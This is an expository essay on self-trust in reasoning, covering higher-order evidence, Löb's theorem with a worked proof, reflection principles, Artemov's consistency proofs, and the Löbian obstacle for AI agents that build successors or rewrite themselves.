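### Evidence that one's own reasoning was impaired

So far she has had no particular reason to suspect her proof of Lemma 12. Adam Elga introduced a case in which a pilot does have reason to suspect her own reasoning, and David Christensen and others have discussed it widely. The pilot reads her gauges and works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then learns that at her altitude she may be suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. In fact she is unaffected and her calculation is correct. Philosophers call the warning higher-order evidence because it is evidence about the quality of her reasoning,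 not about the fuel.

Christensen holds that the pilot should become less confident that she has enough. She can't dismiss the warning by pointing out how clearly her conclusion follows from the readings, because a bad calculation might seem just as clear to a pilot with hypoxia. She therefore has to set her calculation aside when she judges how likely it is to be right. Christensen admits that the pilot then gives the gauge readings less weight than they deserve.

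Some people think the pilot should stay confident because the readings support her conclusion as strongly as they did before the warning, so if she doubts it she seems to be failing to respond to good reasons. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that someone who ignores misleading evidence of this kind may even keep their knowledge, but is still unreasonable, because the same habit would lead them to keep false beliefs when the warning was accurate. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, argues that caution is the proper response even when the warning is misleading, because the warning can deprive the pilot of her reasons, in the sense that she is no longer in a position to rely on them.

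*Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) gives a rule for how far confidence should fall. Roughly, the pilot's confidence should match how often she is right about such things when she feels this sure. Suppose she is 99 percent confident, and pilots who feel that confident are right 99 percent of the time when healthy but only 60 percent of the time with hypoxia. If she knew she had hypoxia, her confidence should fall to 60 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that she has it, her confidence should fall to about 80 percent, halfway between 60 and 99.

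Such figures are often hard to obtain, and it may be unclear which ones apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range, confidently picks a man out of a line-up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. This gives the witness some reason for doubt, but it is hard to accept that the witness should disregard having seen the murderer's face. There is no obvious general rule for weighing the finding about eyewitnesses against what this witness saw.

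Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, argues that someone who gets evidence like the pilot's has a duty to check their reasoning again. He uses this duty, instead of the claim that the warning defeats their justification, to explain why they shouldn't simply keep the belief. This seems the most useful advice for the pilot, but she would do better to radio the readings to someone on the ground than to do the check herself. If she does have hypoxia, it will affect her second calculation as well as her first.

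The mathematician is luckier if she learns in the afternoon that she had a fever when she proved Lemma 12, because she can now check the proof with a clear head. Suppose that half of what she proves with a fever is wrong. A check is then worth 450 hours. If the proof passes, a second independent check is worth about 80 hours. If it passes again, another check is worth about 9 hours, less than the 10 it would take. But if she wrote down only "Lemma 12 holds" and has forgotten the proof, she has nothing to check. Her credence in the lemma should then be about one half until she or someone else proves it again, even if her original proof was correct.

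## Löb's theorem and the limits of self-trust in formal proof

A mathematician who had a fever when she wrote "Lemma 12 holds" can't rely on those words because she may have made a mistake. A machine could avoid such mistakes by deriving everything in a formal system, with rules so exact that a program can check each step, and writing "proved" beside a sentence only after deriving it. The machine should then be able to use any sentence marked "proved" without deriving it again. But if its system contains ordinary arithmetic, it can't prove in general that doing so is safe, even when everything the system proves is true. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

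### How arithmetic can describe proofs

The standard example of such a system is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms give the basic properties of addition and multiplication and allow proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

PA's language is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to give every formula, and every finite list of formulas, its own code number. Whether a list is a proof of a formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which a mechanical calculation can settle. The arithmetical formula Proof(p, φ) means that p is the code of a proof of φ. The provability predicate, □φ, is the formula "there is a number p such that Proof(p, φ)", which means "φ has a proof in PA".

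Löb's argument uses only three facts about this predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them as follows:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 holds because anyone with a proof can compute its code and check that it is a proof, and PA can reproduce the calculation. Condition 2 holds because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of χ. Condition 3 means that PA can prove that the calculation behind condition 1 always works.

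None of these conditions lets PA move from □φ to φ. That step would need the soundness scheme, which consists of every statement of the form □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable in PA, then φ". Someone who thinks that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth will accept all of these statements. Löb's theorem is that PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

### The proof

For any φ, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". If PA proves □φ → φ, then it also proves each line below.

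| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | one half of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 1 and condition 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 2 and condition 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | condition 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the supposition |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
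| 10 | □ψ | line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The supposition enters only at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, including false ones.

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb showed that it is. If PA proves that B is equivalent to □B, then it proves □B → B, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if Lemma 12 is provable, then it is true" only if it can prove Lemma 12. Proving the implication first would not save much work, because the table shows how to turn any proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ that is only moderately longer.

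Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which expresses PA's consistency because an inconsistent system proves everything. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Adding axioms doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise.

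A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system would also prove itself consistent. Löb's theorem matters more to a reasoner that has no doubts about its system. Even if the system deserves complete trust, the reasoner can't prove within it that its proofs are reliable and then use that theorem to shorten its work.

### A written proof and the word "proved"

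Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof from reusing its own lemmas. If a derivation in PA establishes Lemma 12 on line 40, line 900 can use the lemma without mentioning provability. This fits Burge's view that reusing a lemma needs no extra premise.

The machine can also rely on a particular written proof. For any specific number n and any φ, PA proves

Proof(n, φ) → φ.

For any given number n, PA can prove that if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ. If n is such a code, PA can prove φ by following that proof, and the implication follows. If it isn't, PA can confirm this by calculation, and the implication holds because its first half is false. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and writes it as t:φ → φ, where t:φ means that t is a proof of φ. Gödel suggested in 1938 that PA could prove it, and in 1992 Artemov and Tyko Strassen independently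 showed that it can.

So PA can prove the implication for each number n separately, but generally not for all numbers at once, which would give □φ → φ. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, explains why. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but also in structures that contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't code any real list of formulas. PA's theorems must be true in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so PA can't prove that everything with a "proof" is true.

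If the machine's notebook contains the proof of Lemma 12, the machine can therefore calculate the proof's code, check the proof and infer the lemma. If the notebook has only the word "proved" beside the lemma, the machine can infer at most □(Lemma 12), not the lemma itself, even if it can prove that it writes "proved" only after finding a proof.

Artemov's logic of proofs formalizes the fuller kind of notebook, in which each conclusion keeps a term showing how its proof was built. If s is a proof of φ → χ and t is a proof of φ, then s·t is a proof of χ. If t is a proof of φ, then !t is a proof that t is a proof of φ. Nogina combines this logic with the ordinary provability predicate, which clarifies some intermediate cases. If t is a written proof that φ is provable, PA can infer φ, because t:□φ → φ is a theorem. But PA can't always infer φ from the provability of "t is a proof of φ", because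 when φ is 0 = 1, the principle □(t:φ) → φ is equivalent to PA's consistency.

But the machine doesn't always need the full proof. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for every formula, but any one proof uses only finitely many. Artemov points out that PA can prove the soundness of each finite set of its axioms. So if the note lists, say, twelve axioms from which the lemma was proved, the machine can use PA to infer the lemma without seeing the proof. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because those twelve axioms form a weaker system than PA. The machine needs the full proof only if the note doesn't specify which of PA's axioms the proof used.

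A human mathematician who reads "proved in PA" beside Lemma 12 will believe the lemma because she thinks PA's theorems are true. But PA doesn't prove that its theorems are true, so when she uses that belief she is reasoning in a stronger system, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too.

### A rule in place of an implication

Instead of trying to prove □φ → φ, a reasoner could adopt a rule that lets it write down φ after proving □φ. The rule is weaker than the implication, because the implication can also be used under a supposition. At line 8 of Löb's proof, PA passes from □φ to φ on the supposition that ψ is provable, before it has proved either □ψ or □φ. The rule applies only when □φ is a theorem, so with the rule alone the argument stops at line 6.

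The rule is safe as long as the system proves □φ only when φ has a proof. If everything PA proves is true, PA meets this condition, because whenever PA proves □φ, □φ is true, which means φ has a proof. The rule then gives PA no new theorems.

Consistency alone doesn't make it safe for a system to use the rule that lets it infer a statement once it has proved that the statement is provable. Suppose someone adds to PA the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it can't refute that axiom, so the new system is consistent too. But the new system proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, so the rule would let it infer 0 = 1.

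Logicians call this Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, note that PA can't prove that the rule adds no new theorems. If PA is sound, a machine that uses the rule will never prove anything false, but it can't prove this in PA.

The rule can make proofs much shorter. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) described theorems A whose shortest proof is far longer than the shortest proof of □A. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, the gap can be as large as any primitive recursive function, a class that includes 2ⁿ and much faster-growing functions. For some theorem A, for example, the shortest proof of □A has n symbols and every proof of A has more than 2ⁿ.

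One way to get such a theorem is to let N be a huge number with a short definition, such as a tower of a thousand 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "A has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols". If A had a proof that short, A would be false and PA would have proved a falsehood. So A is true. PA can prove A by checking every shorter string of symbols, but any proof of A has at least N symbols, too many for anyone to write.

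However, PA has a short proof of □A. If A is false, then A has a proof with fewer than N symbols, so A is provable. If A is true, a finite search would confirm it, and PA can prove whatever a finite search confirms, so A is again provable. With Parikh's rule, A follows in one more line.

### Weaver's four cases

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers how these limits would affect a machine that acts on its proofs. The machine, M, reasons in a system S that includes PA, and it may perform a certain action only after proving a sentence A. Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which M seems to have every assurance it needs but can't act.

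In the case he calls naturalistic trust, M builds an assistant that also reasons in S and reports when it has proved A. M can prove that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so when the report arrives, M can conclude □A but not A. To conclude A, M has to ask the assistant for the proof and check every line, even though M can tell in advance that the check will succeed.

Reflective trust raises the same problem without the assistant. M itself proves □A, perhaps by finding an algorithm that would certainly produce a proof of A, but that proof is too long to write out. Parikh's theorems show that such cases exist.

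A simple change to what M must prove before it may act solves both cases. If a proof of A permits an action, the designers can also let a proof of □A permit it, or a proof of □□A, and so on. M can then act on its assistant's report even though it still can't prove A. It can also draw consequences from the report. If M has proved □A and A → B, it can prove □B by conditions 1 and 2, so it may do whatever a proof of B permits.

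However, the designers must trust S to be more than consistent. If M reasoned in PA with the added false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, it could prove □A for every sentence A, and the broader permission would let it do anything.

The broader permission doesn't help in the case of reflective coherence. Suppose M may act only after proving that every number n has some property, which Weaver writes as (∀n)A(n). M proves that each instance is provable, (∀n)□A(n), but can't infer the general statement from this. The designers allowed M to act on a proof that the general statement itself is provable, □(∀n)A(n), but M hasn't proved that.

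Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design S to prove (∀n)A(n) whenever it proves (∀n)□A(n). Weaver answers that no consistent system of this kind can. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". We can formalize the following argument in S. If n isn't the code of such a proof, S can verify this by calculation, so A(n) is provable. If n is, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). S therefore proves (∀n)□A(n). If it could then infer (∀n)A(n), it would prove its own consistency.

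Artemov draws a stronger conclusion from nearly the same fact. His procedure takes any list of formulas and constructs a proof in PA that the list isn't a proof of 0 = 1. It finds a limit on how complex the formulas in the list are, uses a definition of truth that works up to that limit, and shows that every line of a correct proof is true by this definition, whereas 0 = 1 is not. PA can also prove that the procedure always works. Artemov argues that PA thereby proves its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended, because Hilbert was asking only about real, finite proofs. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that proofs of this kind establish more than the provability of each instance, since some schemes have no such uniform proof even though all their instances are provable.

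Artemov concedes that the trivial two-case argument also meets his formal definition. He excludes it by requiring that the procedure come from a consistency proof that is convincing in its own right. Whether his result counts as a proof of consistency makes little difference to M. Artemov agrees that PA can't prove the single sentence (∀n)A(n), so M still can't act if it needs that sentence. But if M only needs to know that a given proof doesn't end in a contradiction, the procedure is enough.

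In the remaining case, disjunctive trust, M proves "A or □A" but can't prove either half. M should act whichever half is true, because if A is provable, it is true. But the designers have allowed M to act only on a proof of A or a proof of □A, and it has neither. This is a real gap unless a finite search would confirm A if A were true. In that case, PA proves A → □A, so M can infer □A from either half of the disjunction.

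Weaver shows that the designers can't solve the problem by telling M to ignore provability predicates and treat "A or □A" as "A or A". PA proves "if PA's consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable", which is the second incompleteness theorem stated within PA. Removing both mentions of provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". This amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent, so M would be acting on a falsehood. Weaver's solution to all four cases uses a separate notion, assertibility, which obeys different rules from provability.

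### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were mainly interested in agents that build other agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing an early draft of their paper, describes agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action will achieve its goal, G. It is considering building a successor that reasons in S and follows the same rule. By examining the successor's design, the parent can prove that

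for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(if the successor takes b, then G).

To approve the successor, it needs to prove that

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then G.

The parent can't get from the first statement to the second without the soundness scheme for S, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, S can prove the missing implication for an action b only if it can already prove that the successor achieves G if it takes b. The parent would have to settle every option in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find plans the parent hasn't thought of.

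The same difficulty arises when an agent rewrites its own program. Before the change, it would want to prove that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. Weaver points out that it can't even prove this about its current reasoning.

Letting "provable" permit the same actions as "proved" doesn't remove the obstacle. This would help if the parent could prove □(if I build the successor, then G). But the successor's proofs exist only if the parent builds it, so the most the parent could hope to prove is "if I build the successor, then □G", with provability inside the implication. Weaver explains that the parent is approving every judgement the successor might make, rather than one particular judgement, as in the case of the assistant.

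An agent looking back at its own notebook is in a better position, because each line marked "proved" gives a particular sentence to which it can apply the broader permission, or Parikh's rule. It faces the Löbian obstacle only if it wants to prove in advance that everything it will ever write in the notebook is true.

A parent can get around the obstacle by approving a successor that uses a system weak enough for the parent to prove sound. But that successor must in turn build one that is weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Weaver suggests instead letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. This makes it an assistant whose reports the parent can act on under the broader permission.

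Nada Amin's recent *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* instead proposes that each change a program makes to itself come with a written proof. Whoever approves the change can then check that proof and doesn't need a general guarantee that provable statements are true. But someone has to check each proof as it arrives, whereas the parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work was trying to approve all its successor's actions before seeing any of the proofs.

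## Formal systems designed to trust their own theorems

A reasoner that wants to use a lemma marked "proved in PA" without seeing the proof can add axioms to PA. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". In T₁, the reasoner can infer the lemma from the note that T₀ proves it. If PA's theorems are true, so are the new axioms. But T₁ can't prove its own soundness scheme, "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", so the reasoner can't use a lemma marked "proved in T₁" in the same way. Adding that scheme to T₁ gives T₂, and so on.

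### Towers of theories

Alan Turing studied such towers in 1939, and Solomon Feferman developed a general theory of them in 1962. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) quotes Feferman's remark that the axioms at each new level "shall express a certain trust in the system of axioms" below it.

The tower continues past the finite levels. Let U be the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. Logicians add U's soundness scheme to U to get the next level, and they continue in this way, numbering the levels with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. U is more useful to the machine than any finite level. Every proof in U uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some Tₙ, and U contains the soundness scheme for that Tₙ. The machine can therefore use every note that records its level, but it still can't use one marked only "proved in U".

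Artemov describes a similar tower that adds only consistency statements. Given any derivation in the union of its levels, one can find the level it belongs to, and an axiom from the next level then shows that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. But the union can't prove the single sentence stating its own consistency.

Turing also proved that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", some tower proves it one level above the union. Feferman later showed that towers with a stronger soundness scheme prove every true statement of arithmetic. However, Turing's proof relies on a trick in the program that lists the members of the union. The program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while it tests 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a number fails, the program lists a system that includes the statement that the union is consistent. The union would then prove its own consistency,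 so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The next level has the union's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that no number fails. But to know that the program lists only the intended systems, a reasoner must already know that every number passes.

If each agent builds a weaker successor, the line moves down the tower and must eventually end, because an agent at level 0 can't approve a successor that reasons in PA. Starting at U only postpones this. If the first successor is at level one million, the line ends after at most a million more generations. Starting higher doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

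### Lines of agents that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a line that never ends and in which no agent falls below a fixed strength. Weaver reports that they found two constructions. One of these, known as parametric polymorphism, works roughly as follows. All the agents use one system, which has a symbol κ for a natural number that nobody specifies. Its special axioms have the form

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

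These axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they are vacuously true, so all the theorems are true as well. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on.

Suppose each agent may act only after proving that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. A parent agent knows that its successor will have such a proof before acting. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can infer that nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The parent has checked one step itself, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same system, and the successor can do the same for its own successor.

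The drawback is that each agent proves safety only for an unspecified, finite number of steps. When it sees "proved" beside Lemma 12, it can infer only "if κ > 0, then Lemma 12 holds", and it can't prove that κ is greater than 0.

Removing this restriction would lead to the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described and which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later analysed. Suppose that someone must press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Each day's agent can press it or leave the job to the next day's agent, but it may leave the job only after proving that someone will eventually press the button. Suppose also that each agent can prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Today's agent then reasons as follows:

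1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later.
2. If it presses the button, the job is done.
3. If it proves that someone will press the button later, then someone will, because whatever it proves is true.
4. Someone will therefore press the button in either case, so I may leave it.

Every agent reasons this way, so none presses the button, and each has proved something false. If all the agents share one system, Löb's theorem already implies that the system is inconsistent. If each agent has a different system, every system may be consistent and still prove a falsehood. The restriction to κ > 0 blocks the argument at step 3, because the agent has no proof for the case where κ is 0. Unless it has another proof that a later agent will press the button, it must press the button itself.

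### Implicit commitment

Designers can give a machine whatever axioms they like, but a mathematician who accepts PA has to decide for herself whether to move up to T₁, and PA contains no proof that she should. Many logicians think she doesn't need one because they hold the implicit commitment thesis, which says that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness. Feferman's version, which Horsten quotes, concerns what someone who accepts a system "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds."

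Walter Dean objects that some reasonable philosophies of mathematics support one system and nothing stronger. He calls such systems epistemically stable. His examples are William Tait's finitism, which supports a system weaker than PA, and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a privileged place in our knowledge of arithmetic. If a person can rationally hold such a view, accepting a system doesn't oblige her to accept its soundness.

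Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) answers with an argument about certainty. Brauer calls a person mathematically certain of a statement if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose the mathematician is certain of a system's axioms but doubts the statement "if the axioms prove Lemma 12, then Lemma 12 is true". Her doubt requires a plausible situation in which the lemma is provable from the axioms but false. At least one axiom would also be false in that situation, and she has no grounds for thinking that an axiom could be false.

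The argument applies only to someone who can recognise a description of the system as a description of what she accepts. Brauer says that Tait's finitist can't do this, so finitism is not a counterexample. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, and he defends a slightly weaker one. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* reconciles such positions with the thesis by limiting the commitment to a fixed set of minimal soundness requirements.

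Brauer takes it as obvious that whatever follows from true axioms is true. This is hard to dispute, but Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove it about its own axioms. His argument therefore gives a mathematician working in PA a reason to move to a stronger system, not a way to prove the soundness scheme in PA itself.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the commitment from two assumptions that look weaker. The first is that if a fast procedure turns every proof in system A into a proof in system B, then B carries all the commitments of A. The second is that if a very weak theory can prove that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, anyone who accepts the system is committed to "φ(n) for every n". PA proves each statement of the form "if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ", so adding them all as axioms doesn't change what it proves.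 By the second assumption, anyone who accepts this version of PA is committed to "for every n, if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". By the first, so is anyone who accepts ordinary PA.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that lets a reasoner go from all the instances to the general statement, a step PA can't take. Cezary Cieśliński takes a similar step using believability. On his account, everything a system proves is believable, and a general statement is believable if all its instances are. PA's soundness is then believable, which he treats as a good reason to accept it.

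Horsten asks what kind of justification this could be. He rejects Feferman's claim that a person ought to accept the further principles, but argues that she can come to know that PA is consistent without justifying that belief. Before she thinks about it, she relies on PA's consistency, and by Crispin Wright's standard for presuppositions she is entitled to do so. She then notices that she is disposed to accept whatever PA proves, and realises that her commitment to PA would collapse if she ever derived a contradiction in it. Horsten says that she must now either revise that commitment or believe that PA is consistent. Wright thought this sort of entitlement allows people to trust a presupposition but not to believe it, so Horsten claims more for it than Wright did.

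Horsten makes his claim only for consistency, which is weaker than soundness but still useful. Gadsby notes that a system's consistency is equivalent to the truth of all its theorems of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". If Lemma 12 had that form and were false, a calculation would find a number that fails. PA could reproduce the calculation, so it would prove both the lemma and its negation. A mathematician who knows that PA is consistent may therefore use such a lemma even when her notebook says only "proved in PA". Consistency isn't enough if the lemma says that a number with some property exists, because PA could be consistent and still prove this falsely.

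### Assertible instead of true

Weaver doesn't try to make the machine's theorems provably true. He adds to its system a predicate meaning "is assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The capture axiom says, for every sentence A,

if A, then A is assertible.

Weaver defends the principle "if A, then A is assertible" by stipulating that anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, so a proof of A also gives a proof that A is assertible. He leaves out the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", which is called the release axiom. He argues that adopting it would mean assuming that all proofs are sound, including those that use release.

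A variant of the liar paradox shows why the system must omit the release axiom. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by capture but not assertible by its own meaning, so L is false. With release, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. This is L itself, so L would also be true. Without release, the argument stops at "L is false". Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, because it would let the system prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

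The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Its jump axiom is that all the other axioms are assertible, and the jump axiom is itself assertible by capture. Another axiom is that if A and "A implies B" are assertible, so is B. The system can therefore go through a proof of any length and conclude that each line is assertible.

Weaver then lets the machine act on the statement that a sentence is assertible whenever it could act on the sentence itself. This resolves all four cases in which the machine couldn't act on its own proofs. For example, if the machine proves that every instance of A(n) is provable, it can infer that every instance is assertible. A further axiom then lets it conclude that "A(n) for every n" is assertible, so it may act.

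But the machine still can't conclude that Lemma 12 is true from the fact that it is provable. It can conclude only that the lemma is assertible. Weaver points out that the axioms remain consistent if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1, so the machine can never prove that a sentence is *not* assertible. Weaver proves separately that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The designers have to rely on this theorem for the machine's actions to be safe. Axioms that are consistent but false don't give this protection. For example, if they include the statement that PA is inconsistent, the machine can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

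Weaver extends the method to a line of agents using unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. Natural numbers can't decrease forever, but they can satisfy any finite part of the list. The first agent may act if it proves that its action would make "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent needs only κ₂ repetitions, one fewer, so the first agent can approve it. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard. It also seems open to the procrastination paradox, because activating a successor counts as acting, and nothing in the derivation prevents every agent from only activating the next one.

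### Giving up a condition on belief

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for the logic of belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) considers agents that can think about self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief assumes that an agent believes every theorem of the logic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and, when it believes something, believes that it believes it. These assumptions correspond to the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem holds for belief. The standard logic also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then that contradiction is true", because the "if" part is never true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

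Ahrenbach drops the assumption that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. He requires only that an agent believe φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ, which is a weaker condition. Löb's theorem no longer follows, and an agent can consistently believe that it has no contradictory beliefs. The drawback is that the mathematician might believe Lemma 12 without believing that she believes it, which seems realistic for people.

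It is less realistic for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of a formal system like Peano arithmetic (PA). PA meets the corresponding condition because a calculation can confirm any proof, and the machine's designers can't remove that property.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has a more serious problem. His logics block Löb's theorem, but they are inconsistent for agents that can form the sentence K, "the agent doesn't know K". He keeps the assumptions that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem of the logic. If the agent knew K, then K would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know K. This is K itself, so K is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960, and it doesn't use the assumption that Ahrenbach removes.

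### Proving consistency as a scheme

Artemov leaves PA and the usual notion of proof unchanged, but disputes what a proof of consistency has to establish. He represents consistency as a scheme containing, for each number n, the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A procedure called a selector gives a PA proof of each statement, and a single PA proof, called a verifier, shows that the selector always works. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov notes that this pair is a finite object whose correctness can be checked mechanically. He says that mathematicians already prove schemes this way. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for the coefficients and prove that it works.

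Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that a result of this form is too easy to get. A theory much weaker than PA can prove that even PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 proves every statement in its own consistency scheme. The proof is the two-case argument that Weaver used against reflective coherence. Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov's paper had considered and rejected. Heck answered that the paper had criticised that notion for assuming PA's soundness, and that this criticism didn't apply to Heck's argument.

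Artemov's requirement that the procedure come from a convincing consistency proof excludes Heck's argument. In his November 2026 paper, Artemov acknowledges that judging whether a proof is convincing isn't a formal matter, but says his opponents make such judgements too. For example, PA can prove J. Barkley Rosser's contrived consistency formula, but logicians dismiss it because it doesn't express what they mean by consistency.

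Gadsby's results show that, setting aside Artemov's informal requirement, a system S has a selector proof that a system T is consistent exactly when S can prove that if S is consistent, so is T. This is trivial when S and T are the same, but PA can't prove it when T is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. A reasoner in PA therefore can't use selector proofs to establish the consistency of the next system in a tower where each system adds a statement that the previous one is consistent.

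Critics also say Artemov has proved only that PA *proves* each statement in the scheme, and that concluding the statements are true requires assuming that PA is sound. Artemov can answer this objection for any particular number, because the selector supplies a written proof from which PA can infer the statement, but he can't do so for all numbers at once within PA. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends selector proofs to the standard axioms of set theory but says they don't provide a general way to infer truth from provability.

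Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. This is reasonable for a machine that has its full derivations, since it can use the selector to show that none of them ends in a contradiction. But if the machine has recorded only that Lemma 12 was proved, it has no derivation to give the selector. Even with PA's consistency established, it would need the soundness scheme to infer the lemma from that record, unless the lemma is a claim that every number passes some mechanical test.

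## Self-trust in probabilistic reasoning about logic

A machine that finds only the word "proved" beside Lemma 12 can't in general infer the lemma in Peano arithmetic (PA). But the mathematician manages with a credence of 0.98, and perhaps a machine could also manage by treating whatever it has marked "proved" as very probably true.

Löb's argument breaks down when belief means high probability. Suppose □φ means "I give φ a probability of at least 0.95". The second derivability condition would then require anyone who gives at least 0.95 to both φ and φ → χ to give at least 0.95 to χ. Probability theory guarantees only 0.9, because each statement has up to a 5 percent chance of being false, and they might be false in different cases. Löb's proof uses this condition at its third line, so it fails there. If □φ means complete certainty, the condition holds again, so this way of avoiding Löb's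 argument requires a threshold below 1.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but add that he didn't show that a probabilistic reasoner would trust itself. Showing this first requires a theory of credences about unproved mathematics, which standard probability theory can't provide.

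### Prices for statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a theory of how to assign probabilities to logical sentences. On each day n, a reasoner called a logical inductor sets a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ of a formal language. This is the price of a share that pays a dollar if φ is true, and it serves as the reasoner's credence in φ. Meanwhile, a slow process produces theorems. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner's prices should become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

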